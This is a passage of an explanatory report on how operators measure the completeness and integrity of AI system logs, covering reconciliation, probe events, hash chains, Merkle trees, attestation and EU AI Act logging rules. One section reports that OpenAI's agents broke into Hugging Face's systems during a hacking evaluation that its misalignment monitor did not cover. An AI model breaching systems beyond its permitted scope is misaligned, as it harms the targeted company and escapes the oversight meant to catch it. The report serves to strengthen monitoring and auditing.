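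Size limits are less predictable. Microsoft's Always-On Diagnostics feature deletes its oldest diagnostic logs when they reach a size limit, and the recommended limit is 1,024 MB. A device that writes 50 MB a day would keep about 20 days of logs. If a fault made it write 500 MB a day, it would keep only about two days, just when engineers needed the history. Microsoft's monitoring agents lost data in a similar way in 2024, when new entries replaced old ones that the agents had not yet uploaded.

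Operators often don't know which logs they have until they need them. Brandy Wityak, who investigates incidents for the security company LevelBlue, describes this in *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, a Help Net Security interview about employees' unauthorized use of AI tools. Clients have taken three days to discover that they could not find the logs she asked for or had never stored them, and some were not recording events they believed they were. The first records to disappear are usually firewall entries for connections to AI services, which are often the clearest evidence of what data left the company. Her account comes from companies that had already had an incident, so it may not describe companies in general.

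### How losses multiply

Imagine that the shop's systems produce a million events in a month. Systems connected to logging handle 98% of them, the log captures 99% of those, and 97% of the captured entries have all their required fields:

0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 0.941

About 941,000 of the million events have a usable entry. Of the other 59,000, about 20,000 happened on unconnected systems, 9,800 never reached the log, and 29,100 have entries with a missing field. If 99% of the usable entries arrive by the deadline and 95% of those still exist six months later, an investigator would then have usable entries for about 88.5% of the million events.

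The multiplication is exact if each percentage refers to the events that passed the previous step. Operators often measure the components on different sets of events, perhaps capture on test traffic and fields on last month's live traffic. In that case the multiplication also assumes that the losses are independent. If the three losses (2%, 1% and 3%) overlapped as much as possible, 97% of events would remain usable, compared with 94% if they did not overlap at all. Independence gives a result close to the lower figure, so it is a reasonably cautious assumption for the total.

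Coverage should be measured as the share of events that happen on connected systems, though operators tend to count machines. If one of the shop's 50 servers has no logging, coverage is 98% by server. But if that server handles 10% of the requests, only 90% of events happen on connected systems, so the multiplication should use 90%.

An overall percentage can also hide the loss of a rare kind of event. Suppose the shop has a million requests and 20 configuration events, and its log is missing all 20 configuration events. The log would still be 99.998% complete, but it would not show a changed prompt or a higher refund limit. Operators should calculate completeness separately for each kind of event, starting with those that matter most for safety.

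### Inventories, sequence numbers and heartbeats

The simplest independent evidence is an inventory, a list of the sources that should be sending logs. A program compares the list with the sources that sent logs in the past hour. The operator should build the inventory from something other than the logging system, such as the cloud provider's list of running servers or the load balancer's list of destinations, because a list made from the log would include only sources that already send logs. The fragmented logging that NIST's workshop attendees described makes this harder.

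An inventory can't reveal a source that nobody listed, such as the shop's forgotten 41st copy. It also can't reveal partial losses, because a server that sends nine entries out of ten still counts as connected. Each source can number its events in order so that gaps reveal missing entries. If the log holds numbers 1,204, 1,205 and 1,207 from copy 12, then event 1,206 is missing. If copy 12 issued the numbers 1 to 10,000 in a day and the log holds 9,940 of them, the capture rate for numbered events is 99.4%. Each copy needs its own series, and a restart should begin a new labelled series so that old and new numbers aren't confused.

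Sequence numbers fail to reveal missing records in two cases. A program that crashes or has a bug may never assign a number to an event, which leaves no gap. Records lost at the end of a series also leave no gap, because no later number follows them. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, proposes an experimental format for recording AI systems' decisions, in which each record contains a sequence number and the digest of the previous record. Abak cautions that a partial chain doesn't prove that the chain is complete. If records 1 to 500 arrive and 501 to 520 don't, the log looks the same as that of a system that stopped at 500.

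Abak's remedy is an independent witness, who signs a statement giving the latest record's number and digest, the chain's length and the time. If the witness signed for record 520 at 14:00 and the log ends at 500, at least 20 records are missing. The witness's statement cannot reveal events that the source never recorded. Sequence numbers alone offer little protection against deliberate alteration, because someone who deletes an entry may be able to renumber the rest.

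A heartbeat is a message that a source sends on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has happened. It lets the operator tell a quiet source from a broken one. Each of the shop's 40 copies sends a digest report every minute, and these reports already work as heartbeats. Counting them can also reveal partial losses. A copy should send 1,440 a day, so if the network randomly loses 1% of messages, about 14 will be missing. An alarm that waits for three missed reports in a row would hardly ever sound at that loss rate, because the chance of losing any given three in a row is one in a million.

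The heartbeat has to take the same path as the logs. In Microsoft's 2024 failure, only the uploading part of the agent stopped. A heartbeat in the same upload queue as the log entries would have stopped too, but one sent by another part of the agent could have continued as normal while the entries piled up in local storage. Even on the same path, heartbeats may get through when a fault affects only very long entries or very busy periods, because they are short and regular.

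Customers of a cloud service usually can't install heartbeats inside it, but they can watch the volume of logs they receive. Mitiga advised Microsoft's customers to look for changes or gaps in their own records for the affected weeks, even if Microsoft had not contacted them. Comparing each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks would reveal a sudden halt in logging, but a loss of 2% would probably be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in traffic.

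### Comparing two independent records

Reconciliation means comparing two independently produced records of the same activity to find what is missing from one of them. The shop might compare the log from its gateway, a program that all requests to the model are supposed to pass through, with the model supplier's billing records. If both use the same request identifiers, the shop can match the entries one by one.

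Suppose that on one day the gateway log holds 9,800 request identifiers, the billing records hold 9,600, and 9,500 appear in both. Then 300 requests are only in the gateway log and 100 are only in the billing records. The two records together contain 9,900 different requests, and the gateway log is missing at least 100. Comparing only the totals would suggest that the billing records were missing 200 requests and the gateway log none.

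Some requests may be missing from both. To estimate how many, start with the 9,600 requests in billing. The gateway log contains 9,500 of them, or 98.96%. If it captured the same share of all requests, its 9,800 entries are 98.96% of the total:

total = (gateway entries × billing entries) / entries in both = 9,800 × 9,600 / 9,500 ≈ 9,903

| | In billing | Not in billing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
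| In the gateway log | 9,500 | 300 | 9,800 |
| Not in the gateway log | 100 | about 3 | about 103 |
| Total | 9,600 | about 303 | about 9,903 |

By this estimate, the gateway log is about 99% complete, the billing records are about 97% complete, and about three requests are missing from both. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked.

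The estimate assumes that a request missing from one record is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. Failures that affect both records break this assumption and make the log look more complete than it is. If 500 further requests reached the model through an old test address that bypasses the gateway, and the supplier didn't charge for that address, neither record would contain them. The estimate would still be 9,903, although the true total would be at least 10,400 and the gateway log would be only about 94% complete.

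In Microsoft's 2024 failure, two records failed together. Its Trusted Signing service, which lets customers sign software, lost some of its signing logs, and this led to under-billing, according to both Mitiga and Digitpatrox. The bills apparently depended on the same logs, or on data affected by the same fault. A customer who compared the number of logged signatures with the number on the bill might have found that they matched, because both were too low. An operator should find out where a second record's data come from before relying on it, because a bill that the supplier calculates from the gateway log can't show whether that log is complete.

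The two records can also miss the same requests without sharing any equipment. For example, very long requests may often time out before either the gateway or the billing program finishes writing its entry. The operator can reduce this problem by making separate estimates for long and short requests. A third record, such as a count kept by the model's own server, may reveal requests that both of the others missed, as long as it doesn't share their weaknesses.

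Some mismatches have causes other than missing records. The gateway may block a request before it reaches the model, so it is never billed. If that explains 200 of the 300 requests found only in the gateway log, the shop should leave them out. The estimate for billing then rises from 97% to 99%, while the estimate for the gateway log stays the same because it depends only on the requests in billing. Requests sent just before midnight may fall on different days in the two records. If one program shortens an identifier, the request will not match, and both estimates will be too low.

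Reconciliation can also trace a single action between systems. In Abak's format, the sending and receiving systems each record an instruction. If the sender's record exists and the receiver's doesn't, the result is "missing", which is distinct from "failure". For example, if the shop's assistant has a record of sending a £40 refund instruction but the payment service has no record of receiving it, the refund may still have gone through. Treating the missing record as a failed payment could lead the shop to pay twice.

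### Sending known events

An operator can also send known events, called probe events, through the system and check whether the log records them. The operator knows exactly how many probes it sent, whereas a billing record does not give it an exact total.

*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes a test of this kind on Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. In August 2025, researchers at Datadog created a new agent, changed its authentication and logging settings, shared it with other users and published it. Microsoft's documentation listed all these actions as events that its audit log records. After 30 minutes, the log contained only two kinds of event from the test, and 24 hours later, four of the documented kinds were still missing.

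All four were configuration events. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, turned off conversation logging and published the changes, and the audit log would have recorded none of these steps. They could then have questioned the agent anonymously, leaving no record of the conversation. Multiplying separate loss rates would badly underestimate the chance of losing the whole sequence, because the unrecorded configuration changes would also have kept the later conversations from being recorded.

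Microsoft repaired the logging, and in October the researchers confirmed that all four kinds of event were appearing. By mid-November two were unreliable again. The same test produced records of changes to authentication and to conversation logging only occasionally or not at all. In March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. An operator who tested only in October would have missed the later failure, so probes need to run on a schedule.

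Detecting intermittent faults also requires more than one probe. If the log records a type of event only half the time, a single probe has an even chance of being recorded. The chance that five in a row are all recorded is about 3%.

Knowles also records a dispute over what the log should have contained. The researchers first reported a fifth missing event, but Microsoft replied that this one was working as intended and changed its documentation to match. The correction may well have been right, but it shows that a completeness figure can improve without any change to the log if someone shortens the list of expected events. Operators should therefore keep old versions of the list.

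When every probe succeeds, the operator can calculate how high the loss rate might still be. If the true loss rate is *p*, the chance that the log records all of *n* independent probes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 probes all succeed, the upper limit on the loss rate is about 0.3%, and losing one raises it to about 0.47%. The operator would need about 3,000 successful probes to support a claim that the log loses at most 0.1% of events, and about 30,000 for 0.01%. Even if the log loses 0.1% of events, 1,000 probes will all succeed 37% of the time.

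This calculation applies only to events that the probes represent. Suppose the log fails completely for one hour every day, losing about 4% of events if traffic is steady. If the operator sends 1,000 probes within one randomly chosen minute, there is a 96% chance that all will succeed, and the formula will then give a limit of 0.3%, which is far too low. If the operator instead spreads the probes evenly over the day, about 42 will fall in the bad hour and go unlogged. Probes also need to cover every route and every kind of event in realistic proportions. For example, a thousand short customer questions would not test whether the log records a changed refund limit.

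A probe that actually raises the refund limit exposes the shop to large refunds during the test. The Datadog researchers avoided this kind of risk by using a new agent created for their tests. The operator should also label its probes so it can exclude them from business statistics, but the program that writes the log must not treat labelled events differently, or the probes will test a path that no customer uses.

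### Deliberate sampling

Many operators keep only some of their records because storage is expensive. This differs from accidental loss because the operator knows what share it kept and can choose the records at random. If a random 1% sample contains 30 refusals, the full traffic probably contained about 3,000. An operator that accidentally lost 99% of its records couldn't safely make that calculation, because such losses tend to cluster in busy periods or on faulty machines.

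An operator that logs only a sample of events should report both the share of the intended sample that it recorded and the share of all events that it recorded. If it meant to keep 10,000 of a million events and the log holds 9,900 of them, the first figure is 99% and the second is about 1%. An investigator needs the first to judge whether the logging works and the second to know how much is missing from the log. Each record should include the sampling rate in force at the time, since someone may change it later.

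The sampling method also affects how complete the records are. The kettle refund described earlier left records of five steps. If each system independently kept 10% of its records, all five would be kept for only one request in 100,000. Choosing which records to keep based on the request's identifier avoids this, because every system then keeps or drops the same requests.

A small sample usually misses rare events, even if it is perfectly random. If five improper refunds occur in a month, a 1% sample has a 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, chance of including at least one of them. To have a 95% chance, the shop would have to keep about 45% of all records. An event has to happen about 300 times before a 1% sample is 95% likely to include at least one case. In the earlier example of stray Thai words in Claude's answers, a fault produced about 10 bad conversations in 100,000. A 1% sample would have had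 less than a 10% chance of including any of them.

Operators usually keep every record of the kinds that matter and sample the rest. The shop could keep all configuration events, all errors and all refunds above £100, along with 1% of ordinary questions. Configuration events are so few that keeping them all takes little storage. But as with the stray Thai words, the operator has to know in advance what will matter. Keeping all records for a week or two and sampling only the older ones gives engineers some time to discover what else they should look for.

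### OpenAI's 99.9% figure

In March 2026, OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment, meaning model behaviour that developers did not intend. The monitor, a version of GPT-5.4, received the full conversation, the agent's tool calls and its chain of thought (the text a model writes while working through a problem). More serious cases went to people for review within 30 minutes. The unmonitored traffic, less than 0.1%, came mainly from bespoke or local setups that OpenAI had not yet connected.

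This figure measures coverage, the share of traffic that reached the monitor, and not how much bad behaviour the monitor detected. OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged everything that employees reported independently. A two-list comparison would put the detection rate at 100%, but that may be too high, because employees presumably notice the more obvious cases, which a monitor is also more likely to catch.

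The remaining 0.1% of sessions can still be a large number, such as 20,000 out of 20 million. These sessions aren't a random sample, and bespoke setups among them may have unusual permissions or lack standard safeguards. If serious misbehaviour occurred in one session in 100,000 everywhere, there would be about 200 cases in total, probably with none in the unmonitored sessions. If it were 100 times as common in the unmonitored sessions, they would contain about 20 cases, or 9% of the total.

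To interpret the percentage, a reader would need to know what OpenAI counted and where its total came from. If OpenAI counted sessions, an agent that worked for ten hours would count the same as one that answered a single question. If the unmonitored sessions were 50 times as long as the average monitored one, they would make up nearly 5% of the activity. OpenAI must also have had some record of the unmonitored traffic to estimate its size, and any setup absent from that record would be missing from both parts of the fraction.

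The choice of workloads mattered most. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published that August, acknowledges that monitoring of chains of thought had focused on internal coding rather than on research workloads, which include training and evaluation. The 99.9% figure could therefore have been accurate and still have excluded the evaluation that led to the break-in. If OpenAI had run 20 million coding sessions and, say, 5 million unmonitored research sessions, coverage of the two together would have been about 80%.

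OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload in which a model is connected to tools. It claims that the expanded system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI reconstructed this timeline itself, when it already knew what to look for. The company is also adding regular automated tests of its controls, which could provide evidence about future incidents that doesn't depend on hindsight.

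## Can records be protected from alteration, and can a provider prove which model ran?

Cryptography can reveal almost any alteration to a stored record if someone outside the operator's control holds a recent digest of the log and checks the log against it. With suitable hardware, a provider can also give customers strong evidence of which software its servers loaded. Neither technique can recover an event that was never recorded, so operators still need to estimate how many events are missing from their logs.

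### Hash chains

A person who changes a refund limit without permission may also be able to edit the log entry about it. A hash chain exposes such edits by making each entry's digest depend on all the entries before it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, give the classic form:

C(i) = H(C(i−1) ‖ X(i))

- *X(i)* is the text of entry *i*.
- *C(i)* is the digest stored with entry *i*. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of an earlier digest.
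- *H* is the hash function, and ‖ means that the program joins the two pieces of text end to end before hashing them.

Here is a log with three entries. The digests are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Digest in the original log | Correct digest if entry 2 gives the new limit as £150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 13:00, refund limit is £100 | a3f1 | a3f1 |
| 2. 13:30, Dana raises the refund limit to £1,000 | 7c09 | 1d84 |
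| 3. 14:02, refund of £40 allowed | e5b2 | 90ac |

Suppose Dana later changes "£1,000" to "£150" in entry 2 and leaves the digests unchanged. A program that recalculates the chain gets 1d84 for entry 2, finds 7c09 in the log and raises an alarm. If Dana also replaces 7c09 with 1d84, the program finds a mismatch at entry 3 instead, because that entry's digest, e5b2, depended on 7c09.

To hide the edit, Dana has to recalculate every digest from entry 2 to the end, which takes a computer very little time for a short log. The new chain (a3f1, 1d84, 90ac) is consistent, and someone who has only this log can't tell that it replaced another. Dana could also delete entries 2 and 3, which would leave a valid chain that ends earlier. In both cases, a copy of e5b2 stored somewhere Dana can't reach would reveal the change, because the log would no longer end with that digest.

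The copy also has to be recent. If the shop sends its latest digest to an outside company every hour, Dana can rewrite the 13:30 entry before 14:00 without contradicting a saved digest. Configuration events are rare, so the shop could send a digest after each one.

Signing each digest with a secret key stops anyone without the key from recalculating the chain. But the logging server needs the key to sign new entries, so an intruder who controls the server may be able to sign a false history. Older designs assume that the server can be trusted until it is compromised, and they protect only the entries made before then. Crosby and Wallach instead treat the server as untrusted from the start. In their design, every program that submits an event must immediately pass the digest it gets back to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest.

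The auditors also have to check the digests. A server operator who knows that nobody will ever check a particular digest can alter the entries it covers without risk of detection. Auditors can check only a random sample and still be very likely to detect repeated tampering, as long as the operator can't predict the sample.

Sharing a digest can reveal the original text if that text is easy to guess. Abak warns that outsiders can hash likely values until one matches. If the shop shared a separate digest of its refund limit, a program could try every whole number of pounds up to £10,000 almost instantly. Adding a long random string to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the shop keeps the string secret.

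### Merkle trees and their two proofs

To confirm that an old entry belongs to a hash-chained log, an auditor needs information about every entry between it and the latest digest. Crosby and Wallach calculate that for a random event in a log of 80 million, this takes an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 MB, compared with about 3 KB for their alternative.

It uses a Merkle tree, in which a program hashes each entry, then hashes the digests together in pairs, and repeats this until one digest remains, called the root. This is the tree for seven entries, where "1–2" is the digest that covers entries 1 and 2:

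```
                  root
               /        \
           1–4            5–7
          /   \          /   \
       1–2     3–4    5–6     7
       / \     / \    / \
      1   2   3   4  5   6
```

An **inclusion proof** shows that an entry is in the log. Suppose an auditor has the root and wants to check entry 4. The log's operator sends the entry with three digests, which cover entry 3, entries 1–2 and entries 5–7. The auditor hashes entry 4, combines the result with the digest for 3 to get the digest for 3–4, combines that with the digest for 1–2 to get the one for 1–4, and combines that with the digest for 5–7. If the final result equals the root, entry 4 is in the log exactly as the operator sent it, because changing even one character would produce a different root.

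Doubling the size of the log adds one digest to this proof. A log of a million entries needs at most 20 digests (log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9), which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

A **consistency proof** shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose the auditor saved the root, digest 1–4, when the log had four entries. The log now has seven entries, and the operator sends one digest, 5–7. If combining it with the saved digest gives the new root, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. If somebody had edited entry 2, the new tree would contain a different 1–4, and the combined digest wouldn't match the new root.

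The proof is longer when the old tree doesn't appear whole inside the new one. If the auditor's saved root covered six entries, the operator would send the digests for entries 1–4, entries 5–6 and entry 7. Combining the first two should give the old root, and adding the third in the right place should give the new one. For a million entries, a consistency proof contains at most 21 digests.

These examples follow *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an experimental internet standard by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling. In the standard, the program also puts one marker in front of entries before hashing them and a different marker in front of pairs of digests. Without these markers, a dishonest operator might be able to present a pair of digests as a log entry.

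Computing speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, while the shop's million events a month average less than one every two seconds.

The same tree can help with retention. The design also lets the program that submits an event flag it as important, and every digest above a flagged entry is flagged too. If the shop flags all configuration events, an investigator can ask for the complete list and verify that the operator has left none out, because every branch the operator skips must be visibly unflagged. The shop can also delete routine entries after 30 days and prove that it deleted nothing flagged. Both uses depend on the submitting program setting the flag correctly.

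### Public logs

A transparency log is a Merkle tree that outsiders can inspect. Laurie and colleagues designed theirs for the certificates that browsers use to confirm they have reached a real website, such as a bank's. An authority that issues a certificate for the bank's address to the wrong person puts customers at risk, and the bank may never find out. If authorities publish every certificate in a log, the bank can search the log for certificates it didn't request.

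The log's operator answers each submission with a signed timestamp, which commits the operator to adding the certificate within a fixed period. If the operator later can't produce an inclusion proof, the timestamp is evidence against the operator. A bad certificate can be in use for up to twice that period before auditors can see it. The log doesn't identify certificates as bad, so the bank then has to notice the certificate and ask for its withdrawal.

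A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log and show one to the bank and the other to everyone else. Every proof would succeed within each version, so the bank would discover the deception only by comparing its root with someone else's. The standard doesn't define how to make this comparison, and Laurie and colleagues conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Requiring every certificate to appear in several logs makes the deception harder, since more operators would have to cooperate.

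Some companies now offer similar protection for AI telemetry. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the vendor, describe one such platform in *Traccia*. It stores OpenTelemetry records in a "hashed trace ledger" and attaches digests to the reports it produces for regulators. A prospective customer should ask who else holds the latest digest, because someone who controls the ledger and every copy of its digests can rewrite them together.

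### Signed model files

A digest shows that a model file hasn't changed, and a digital signature also shows who vouched for it. The publisher lists the digest of every file in a release, including the weights and the settings needed to run them, and signs the list with a private key. Users check the signature with the matching public key, then hash their own files and compare the digests with those on the list. Large models often come in dozens of files, and this check reveals whether any are missing or swapped.

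A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these files. It doesn't show that the model is safe, that a server has loaded it, or that it is the current version. The outdated weights on copy 27 in the earlier example could have had a valid signature.

Users also need a trustworthy source for the public key. An intruder who replaces a model can sign the replacement with a new key and include that key in the download. Abak therefore requires the person checking a record to have accepted the key beforehand, rather than trusting a key included in the record.

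If a thief steals the private key, the publisher has to revoke it, which casts doubt on everything signed with it. The date inside a signed record doesn't show that it was signed before the theft, because the thief can write any date. Evidence from elsewhere can help, such as a trustworthy transparency log that included the model's digest a month before the theft, since the thief can't have created that entry.

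### Remote attestation

None of this shows what a server is actually running, and the digests that the shop's copies report about themselves are only as trustworthy as the copies. Remote attestation avoids relying on a copy's own report by having hardware sign a statement about which software it loaded. The usual steps are:

1. As the server starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, and a security chip keeps the results. Together they form the measurement.
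2. The chip signs the measurement with a private key that never leaves it.
3. The customer's program checks the signature and looks for the measurement in a published list of approved releases.
4. If the measurement is on the list, the program encrypts its request so that only this server can read it.

Without the last step, a provider could attest a correctly configured server but answer the customer from a different one. The customer also needs to know that the statement is current, so many systems let the customer send a random number for the chip to include in what it signs.

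Apple has used this approach since 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac to handle alone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the user's device sends data only to servers whose measurements match a release in a public, append-only log. If an Apple engineer installed an unlisted version, users' devices would not send it any data. Apple promises to publish the software for researchers within 90 days of listing it, or sooner if an update replaces it. A release can therefore run for weeks before outsiders can examine its software.

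#### What users still have to trust

Attestation relies on a private key held in the server's chip, and someone who extracted that key could attach a valid signature to any measurement. To make tampering harder, Apple photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing it, fits a switch that detects opening, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the server reaches the data centre. Apple's system also spreads requests across servers without regard to who the user is, so an attacker who takes over one server can't target a particular user.

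Users also have to trust the program on their own device that compares the measurements, and Apple writes that program too. A match shows only that the server started a listed release, so if Apple listed a release with a serious fault, every check would still succeed.

Apple has since extended the service to Google's data centres, where the servers use chips from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that attestation there relies on at least two independent vendors for parts that could leak users' data, so one vendor's compromised key shouldn't be enough to fake it. The new servers were to receive the full set of protections gradually over a summer preview period, so users had less protection during that time than the finished design offers.

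These are Apple's descriptions of its own system. Apple has given outsiders some means of checking them, including research tools announced in its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

#### What can change after start-up

A start-up measurement describes a server only at the moment it starts, and on an ordinary server an engineer could log in later and install something else. Apple tries to prevent this by allowing its servers to run only code on a signed list, which nobody can change while the server is running, and by giving engineers no remote login. The model files have the same integrity protection as the code, which matters because a measurement that left out the weights couldn't show which model ran.

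Data can still change. Each request comes with its own prompt and settings, and some services on an Apple server read configuration that can change while they run. If the shop used attested servers but kept its refund limit in a database, the measurement would be the same at 09:00 and 15:00, even if someone raised the limit at 13:30. The shop could make the limit part of the measured software, but then every change would require a new release. Instead, the measured software could record each change in an outside log before applying it.

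Strict attestation can also make safety monitoring harder. To protect privacy, Apple's servers have no general-purpose logging, and only logs and metrics that Apple specified in advance can leave them. An operator that copied this design would have to decide before each release which safety events to record. It couldn't search old conversations for an unforeseen symptom, such as the stray Thai words in Claude's answers.

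### Checking the computation itself

Another way to find out which model ran is to check its calculations. Cai and colleagues mention zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove mathematically, without revealing the weights, that it ran a model correctly. For large language models, these proofs still require substantial extra computation.

A verifier with a copy of the approved weights can check the provider with less computation by repeating only some of the work, as two methods from 2025 do. In TOPLOC, the provider sends a compact summary of the model's intermediate values with each answer, and the verifier checks that its copy produces nearly the same values. DiFR, also covered in the comparison of customers' statistical tests, can use the random seed, the number that determines all the "random" choices in an answer.

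The seed lets a verifier work out which word the approved model should have produced. Suppose that model gives "refund" a probability of 60% and "replacement" 40%, and the program picks "refund" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.60. If the verifier knows from the seed that the number was 0.37, it expects "refund". A quantised substitute that gives "refund" only 57% would produce a different word whenever the number fell between 0.57 and 0.60, which happens 3% of the time.

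Over 1,000 choices like this, the substitute would produce about 30 disagreements, while an honest server whose rounding shifted the probability by 0.1 percentage points would produce about one. Without the seed, a test would need about 4,200 samples from each model to distinguish 60% from 57%, according to the earlier formula for comparing accuracies. Real answers contain choices with many different probabilities, so the gain from knowing the seed will vary.

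The verifier can run the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one pass and compare every position. This is much faster than generating a new answer one token at a time, and a disagreement at one position doesn't affect the positions after it.

The verifier can also check a sample. If a provider uses a substitute model for 10% of its answers, 30 randomly chosen answers will include at least one from the substitute 96% of the time. The provider has to commit to the seed or the summary before it learns which answers the verifier will choose. Otherwise, it could run the approved model only for those answers, or search for a seed that makes a substitute's answer look right.

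To verify which model ran, customers of closed models such as Claude or GPT would have to rely on an auditor with access to the weights. The verifier also needs the complete input, because a hidden system prompt would cause a mismatch even if the provider ran the approved model. A perfect match still doesn't verify the filters, tools and permissions around the model.

### Events that nobody submitted

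A hash chain or Merkle tree protects only the entries that programs submit to it. If someone raises the refund limit through a route that isn't logged, the log will have no entry for the change. Every inclusion proof will still succeed and each new root will still be consistent with the last, so these checks won't reveal the missing entry.

A partial remedy is to make unlogged actions useless. Laurie and colleagues intend browsers eventually to reject certificates that aren't in a log, which would effectively force certificate authorities to log every certificate. Apple's devices already reject servers running unlisted software. The shop could likewise have its payment service ignore any new refund limit that arrives without an inclusion proof, but an engineer who can edit the service's database directly could bypass the check. The remedy also doesn't work for events that don't require approval,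 such as a model giving a customer bad legal advice.

AIREP, an experimental record format that Abak published in August 2026 and revised that September, explicitly distinguishes integrity from completeness. It splits what many systems log as a single event into four kinds of record, so that evidence of one stage can't be mistaken for evidence of the next.

| Record | What it might report at the shop | What it leaves open |
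|---|---|---|
| Decision | The rules allow a £40 refund | Whether anyone sent the instruction |
| Control | The assistant sent the instruction, or the payment service received it | Whether the payment service acted on it |
| Execution | The payment service paid | Whether the money arrived |
| Effect | Someone saw the money in the customer's account | Whether the refund was the right decision |

Control and execution records each include a digest of the action. If the shop authorised £40 and the payment service paid £400, the digests will differ.

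AIREP then rates each record's integrity separately. At the lowest level, "Core", the format and digests are consistent, but anyone could have fabricated the whole chain. "Authenticated" adds a signature from a key that the verifier has accepted. "Witnessed" adds a recent statement from an independent witness, as described earlier. One person can hold two keys, so a different key doesn't make a witness independent, and the verifier has to decide explicitly whom to accept. A dishonest witness could still sign two conflicting histories.

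Even a witnessed record can be false. A payment service with a valid key can sign a report of a refund it never made, and it can leave out real refunds.

If the program that compares the records finds no failures but some records are missing, its overall result is "incomplete". To check total coverage, the program also needs a list of what should exist. Suppose the shop orders all 40 copies of its assistant to stop and has full records for 37 of them. Without a list of the 40, the program reports total coverage as "not evaluated", because it can't detect that the other three are missing.

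Abak's evaluation mainly tested whether software follows the specification. All 54 commands in the project's own release test succeeded. The project also applied the format to Hermes, an AI agent from Nous Research, using 11 synthetic scenarios and 31 generated records. These included a refused approval, an instruction that nobody carried out, and an action that differed from the authorised one.

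Two outsiders also wrote software for the format. Emek Can Doğru wrote a program that creates records under version 0.1.2, and both of the project's verifiers accepted its output at the first attempt. Joel Hillier wrote a verifier for version 0.2 that agreed with the expected results in 17 of 18 cases, and the project attributes the one disagreement to a mistake in the expected result. Hillier's materials included the expected results, so this wasn't a blind test. Because the two programs use different versions, they don't show that independently written software can exchange AIREP records.

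The evaluation didn't measure speed, storage or reliability in live use, and the project doesn't claim to have had a comprehensive outside security audit. The synthetic scenarios show that the comparison program can report a missing record when the expected records are specified, but they don't estimate how often a deployed system would fail to create one.

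## What must operators record, and which changes need fresh approval?

The European Union has passed a law that will require automatic logging in some AI systems starting in December 2027. US rules for medical devices are already in force and are the most exact about which changes need fresh approval. The newest US guidance on AI incidents is voluntary, and an international standard on AI logging was still a draft in June 2026. None of these seems to set a figure for how complete a log must be.

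### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets detailed technical requirements for "high-risk" systems. High-risk systems include those for uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces) and selecting job applicants. They also include AI in certain products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The shop's refund assistant would probably not be high-risk, but a program that ranked the shop's job applicants probably would be.

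The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed these requirements. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems, according to *Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of the logging article.

Under the Act, a system's provider is the party that develops it, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the party that uses it. If the shop bought its ranking program from a software company, the company would be the provider and the shop the deployer.

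Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification"
- helping with post-market monitoring under Article 72, in which the provider follows how the system performs after release
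- monitoring the system's operation under Article 26(5), which concerns deployers

The article doesn't mention prompts, thresholds or model versions, but the first purpose seems to require logging configuration changes. If the log didn't record a change to the ranking program's prompt, nobody could use the log to tell whether the change was substantial.

For remote biometric identification, the article also requires the log to give at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. If an operator lowered the similarity score that counts as a match from 0.90 to 0.80, the system would pick out more strangers, but none of these four items would show the change. The operator would have to log it under the article's general purposes. The minimum also doesn't include the input for searches that found nothing, which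 an investigator would need to find out why the system missed someone.

#### What the article leaves open

Article 12 sets no minimum share of events that the log must capture, no test for measuring that share and no deadline for entries to arrive. If the ranking program's log lost 5% of its entries at busy times, it wouldn't be clear from the text whether it complied. The closest the article comes to a standard is requiring a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". A regulator could reasonably decide that a 5% loss doesn't meet this requirement for a program that affects people's jobs, but the provider has to choose a target before it knows the regulator's view.

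Which events operators must record is also open to dispute. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual system-level logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors are insufficient where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. Many serious failures in such work come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For example, a log could show that a manager approved the program's shortlist but not whether the manager had opened any of the applications. This is an interpretation of Article 12 that regulators may not accept.

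Article 12 doesn't say how long anyone must keep the entries either. Articles 19 and 26 deal with retention, for providers and deployers respectively.

### When a change is "substantial"

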